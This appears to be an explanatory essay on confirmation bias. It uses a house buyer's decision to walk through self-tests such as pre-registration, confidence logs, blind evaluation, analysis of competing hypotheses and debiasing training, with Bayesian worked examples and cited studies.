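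A related exercise, trying to explain how complex policies work, did even worse when researchers repeated it. A 2013 experiment had suggested that it made people more politically moderate. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three replications, with between 306 and 405 participants each, in which none of the key effects was statistically significant. A self-test may not work even when, as here, it is easy to see why it might make people humbler.

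The buyer can defeat the purpose by writing a weak case against the house and then refuting it. She can check whether her case raises anything she would need to ask a builder about, such as a gutter that may have been leaking into the roof timbers for years, rather than just a slightly dark kitchen. The exercise can also sway her too far against the house, since arguing for an assigned side shifted people's own opinions in Little and Nunnari's experiment. If she feels less keen on the house afterwards, she should ask which new fact or argument changed her mind.

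### Saying beforehand what would change her mind

Before the survey arrives, the buyer could send her sister a dated message saying that she will pull out if repairs would cost over £20,000 or the surveyor finds signs of movement. She could add that she will ask two builders about the damp and then stop, whatever they say. This informal pre-registration would make it easier to notice if she moved the limit once she knew the cost, or kept ringing builders until one reassured her.

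Her limits must be strict enough that a bad house would probably break them. Suppose she thinks the house is as likely to be a bad purchase as a good one, and that her limits would rule out 60% of bad houses and 5% of good ones. If the house passes, her confidence that it is a good purchase should rise from 50% to about 70%. If her limits are so loose that hardly any bad house would break them, she will learn almost nothing from a pass.

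She may also be bad at predicting how she will react to news. To investigate this in political reasoning, Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, told one group facts that might bear on a moral or political opinion, then asked for the opinion. They asked another group what their opinion would be if the same facts were true. If the real facts change opinions less than people predict, people may be resisting the facts once they have to accept them.

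The buyer can have a good reason to change her limits. If the seller agrees to pay for the roof, a £40,000 quote no longer matters much. She should write down the new limit and the reason for it, so that her sister can judge whether the reason would have been just as good if the change had counted against the house.

### Dates and numbers

A buyer who wrote nothing down beforehand may still be able to work out when she decided. Suppose her message gives three reasons for buying, all of which she learned on or after 6 May: the structure isn't moving, the damp comes from the gutter, and the roof will cost £12,000. If she finds a text from 3 May telling a friend that she is definitely buying the house, none of those reasons can have led to her original decision.

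The reasons a buyer added after her decision could still be keeping her from changing her mind. The dates show which reasons came later, but she still has to ask whether she would have pulled out without them. Many decisions also have no exact date. In her excitement, she might have told her friend that she was definitely buying, while still intending to wait for the survey.

She can learn more by recording how confident she is before and after each piece of evidence. The log below shows her confidence that repairs will cost less than £20,000.

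| Date | What happened | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May | She visits again and chooses a place for the piano | 60% | 80% |
| 6 May | The survey gives the roof a rating of 3 | 80% | 80% |
| 7 May | The surveyor tells her the damp patch is below a gutter joint | 80% | 89% |
| 8 May | The roofer quotes £12,000 | 89% | 95% |

Two of the entries look wrong. Choosing a place for the piano gave her no information about the cost of repairs, but it raised her confidence as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.7 should have. The roof's rating should have lowered her confidence, but it had no effect. She might be able to explain the second entry, for example if she had already noticed the slipped tiles and allowed for them, but the first seems harder to justify.

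A log also helps her avoid counting the same evidence twice. If she thinks about the gutter again on 9 May and feels even surer, she can see that she has already counted it. Over many decisions, the rises and falls in her confidence should roughly balance in total size. If her confidence nearly always grows once she has started to like something, and bad news hardly ever lowers it, she probably isn't weighing the bad news properly.

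She has to write the numbers down at the time, because people tend to remember their earlier opinions as closer to their current ones than they were. Even then, the log can't show whether wishful thinking had already raised her first entry to 60%.

### Judging without knowing the answer

To keep her wish from affecting how she reads the survey, the buyer could ask her sister to remove the address and photographs and mix the survey with two of other people's houses. The buyer writes down an estimate of the repair costs for all three, then learns which house is hers. If her estimate for that house falls from £30,000 to £15,000 once she knows, she should have to explain what she learned about the repairs from the address. The advisers who saw the ball before the commission gave less selfish advice, which is some reason to think that estimating first would help her too.

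The method fails if she recognises the house from the damp rear wall. It also can't help with evidence she never collected. If she hung up on the surveyor too early, her sister can't show her what the surveyor would have said next.

She could instead give the evidence to someone who doesn't know her conclusion. She should send the entire survey and ask "What do you think the repairs will cost?", not "This looks all right, doesn't it?" Scientists take similar precautions when they judge samples. *Scientists Exaggerate Results Without Blind Trials, Study Claims* (Drug Discovery and Development, 2015) describes a review by Australian biologists that found experiments produced results 27% stronger when researchers knew which samples they were testing.

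A friend may guess what she wants to hear, especially if she has been talking about the piano for a month. She can also get round the test by asking five friends and remembering the most cheerful answer. She should decide which friends to ask before she hears from any of them.

An AI assistant could also act as a critic, but *Confirmation bias* (2025), a controlled study, found that people who answered questions with a language model's help did worse than the model alone. In an exploratory analysis, seeing arguments made people more accurate in the rare cases where the model was wrong.

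### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach analysts a more elaborate method called *analysis of competing hypotheses*, or ACH. Richards Heuer, who had worked for the CIA, designed it to stop analysts from settling on one explanation and looking only for evidence that fits. It works roughly like this:

1. The analyst lists all the plausible hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side.
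2. She rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
3. She removes evidence that doesn't help to distinguish between the hypotheses.
4. She adds up only the negative ratings. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it counts as the most likely.

The table helps someone who has considered only one explanation, because it makes her check how well each fact fits the other explanations. But the last step discards evidence that supports a hypothesis. Suppose the buyer thinks that a leaking gutter and condensation are equally likely causes of the damp, and that four findings are independent given either cause. Each percentage is the probability of a finding under one of the explanations.

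| Finding | Probability if gutter | Probability if condensation | ACH rating for gutter | ACH rating for condensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patch is below a gutter joint | 90% | 30% | +2 | 0 |
| It grew after heavy rain | 80% | 40% | +2 | 0 |
| The plaster has a brown stain | 60% | 30% | +1 | 0 |
| It didn't shrink during two dry weeks | 10% | 40% | −2 | 0 |

The gutter has a score of −2 and condensation has no negative score, so ACH favours condensation. But the likelihood ratios for the gutter are 3, 2, 2 and 1/4, which multiply to 3, so by Bayes' rule the gutter is 75% likely if both causes were equally likely at the start. ACH also does not include the starting odds. Dhami et al. (2019) point out that it will therefore depart from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses are initially much more probable than others. If nine in ten damp patches on such walls came from gutters, the gutter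 would be 96% likely, but the ACH scores would not change.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018). They randomly assigned half to learn and use ACH, and let the other half work however they liked. All the analysts judged how likely a detained man was to belong to each of four tribes. They had 12 clues about him, such as which languages he spoke, and knew how common each tribe was and how common each clue was within each tribe.

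The ACH group was better at judging which clues were useful, but the other group was slightly more accurate about the man's tribe, and its probabilities were more consistent with one another. Dhami and colleagues found that the ACH group was also less likely to consider how common each tribe was. Most analysts in the other group had arranged the clues in a table without being told to, so the trial mainly compared ACH with what trained people already do.

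Mandel and colleagues improved the answers much more by correcting them afterwards. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaged the answers of different analysts. Together these steps reduced the average error by 61%. The buyer could similarly ask several people for separate estimates of the repair cost and average them.

Other trials of ACH have also given it little support. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues found that it reduced confirmation bias only in people who weren't analysts. In 2020 Enide Maegherman and colleagues had 191 law students investigate a suspect. Those who had learned ACH judged the suspect's guilt no differently from the others, and only about a third of them used the table. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* found no evidence that ACH improves judgements of probability.

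But the analysts in the British trial presumably didn't care which tribe the man came from, so the trial is poor evidence of how ACH would affect someone who badly wants a particular answer. For the house buyer, the table is probably the most promising part of ACH. She could list several possible causes of the damp and fill in the probabilities, then use all of them, along with her starting odds, instead of adding up only the negative ratings.

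### Whether training helps

Training in these habits has had better results than ACH. *Debiasing Decisions* reports two experiments in which a single session of playing a computer game or watching a video about several biases had medium to large effects. One of the experiments covered confirmation bias.

Such training may help even when nobody reminds people of it. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* describes a field experiment in which business students worked on a case where the solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis was the inferior one. Some had played a training game an average of 18 days earlier, and others played it afterwards. The researchers disguised the connection between the two tasks. Students who had trained first chose the inferior solution 29% less often.

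In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (2025), Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues gave a 40-minute debiasing session to 71 people who assess risks such as floods and terrorism for a European government, and to 118 master's students. Confirmation bias fell in both groups but did not disappear. The study had no untrained comparison group, so part of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice. Participants who thought they were less biased than others showed neither more nor less confirmation bias than the rest, which is another reason not to rely on feeling unbiased.

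These studies mostly measured how people test hypotheses they have no strong wish to believe. The buyer might learn to look for evidence against a theory about a business and still forget to do it when she reads her survey.

### Testing only the unwelcome beliefs

People can use self-tests selectively. A buyer who checks her reasoning only when the evidence is against a house she wants could become more biased, even if she does every test honestly.

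Suppose she has four independent findings, two in favour of the house and two against, each with a likelihood ratio of 3 in its own direction. They cancel out, so if she started at 50%, she should stay there. Now suppose each finding has flaws that would reduce its ratio to 1.5 if she examined it closely. If she examines all four, or none, she correctly stays at 50%. If she examines only the two unwelcome ones, her odds become (3 × 3) ÷ (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, and she ends up 80% confident.

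She needs a way to choose what to test that doesn't depend on what she hopes to find. For example, she could test every finding that would change the cost of the house by more than £5,000, or the three entries in her log that changed her confidence the most. She could also let her sister choose.

### When a pass becomes an excuse

A person can treat passing a test as another argument for the conclusion. The buyer might tell her sister that she has considered the opposite, written the case against the house and imagined being a stranger, and that she still wants to buy it. The more often someone making excuses would also pass these tests, the less her passing them shows.

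Suppose that 90% of people who reason from the evidence pass an imagined test, as do 70% of people who reason toward a conclusion they want. If someone starts out 50% confident that she reasoned from the evidence, passing should raise her confidence to only 56%. Suppose a test based on dated records is harder to pass by accident or self-deception, so that 90% of the first group pass but only 30% of the second. Passing that test instead should raise her confidence from 50% to 75%.

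Running several imagined tests also adds less than it seems to. If she can persuade herself that a £40,000 quote wouldn't have worried her much, she can probably persuade herself that she would give her sister the same advice, so the second test adds little to the first. A friend's independent estimate of the repairs would add more.

### After a failed test

Suppose the buyer looks at her log and can't explain why choosing a place for the piano made her more confident about the repairs. Her mistake is evidence about her reasoning, not about the roof, so she shouldn't conclude from it that the repairs will be expensive. If she gave up the house to prove that she could be objective, she would again be choosing a conclusion for the wrong reason.

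She should go back to her last estimate before the mistake, which was 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If she doubts that figure too, she can ask what estimate she would have given for a similar house she didn't want. She should still give the survey full weight, because the surveyor would have reported the same roof condition whatever she hoped. If a rating of 3 is half as likely when repairs will cost less than £20,000 as when they will cost more, it halves her odds to 0.75 to 1, or 43%. The drop from 60% comes from the roof's rating and includes no penalty for failing the test.

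She should then discount the arguments she gathered after making up her mind. The damp patch is still below the gutter joint, and in principle she could keep that fact and adjust for how she found it, as a listener can when she knows how a clever arguer selects evidence. But she hung up before the surveyor had finished and may not remember which other warnings she dismissed, so it is simpler to collect the evidence again.

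This time she writes a list of questions for the surveyor and stays on the phone until he has answered them all. She also decides to get two more quotes for the roof and to count both. If the seller wants an answer before she can do this, she will have to decide using the 43%. But suppose she has time, and the surveyor's full answers, including the one about the gutter joint, double her odds. If the two new quotes then triple them, she will reach 4.5 to 1, or 82%, and can buy the house.
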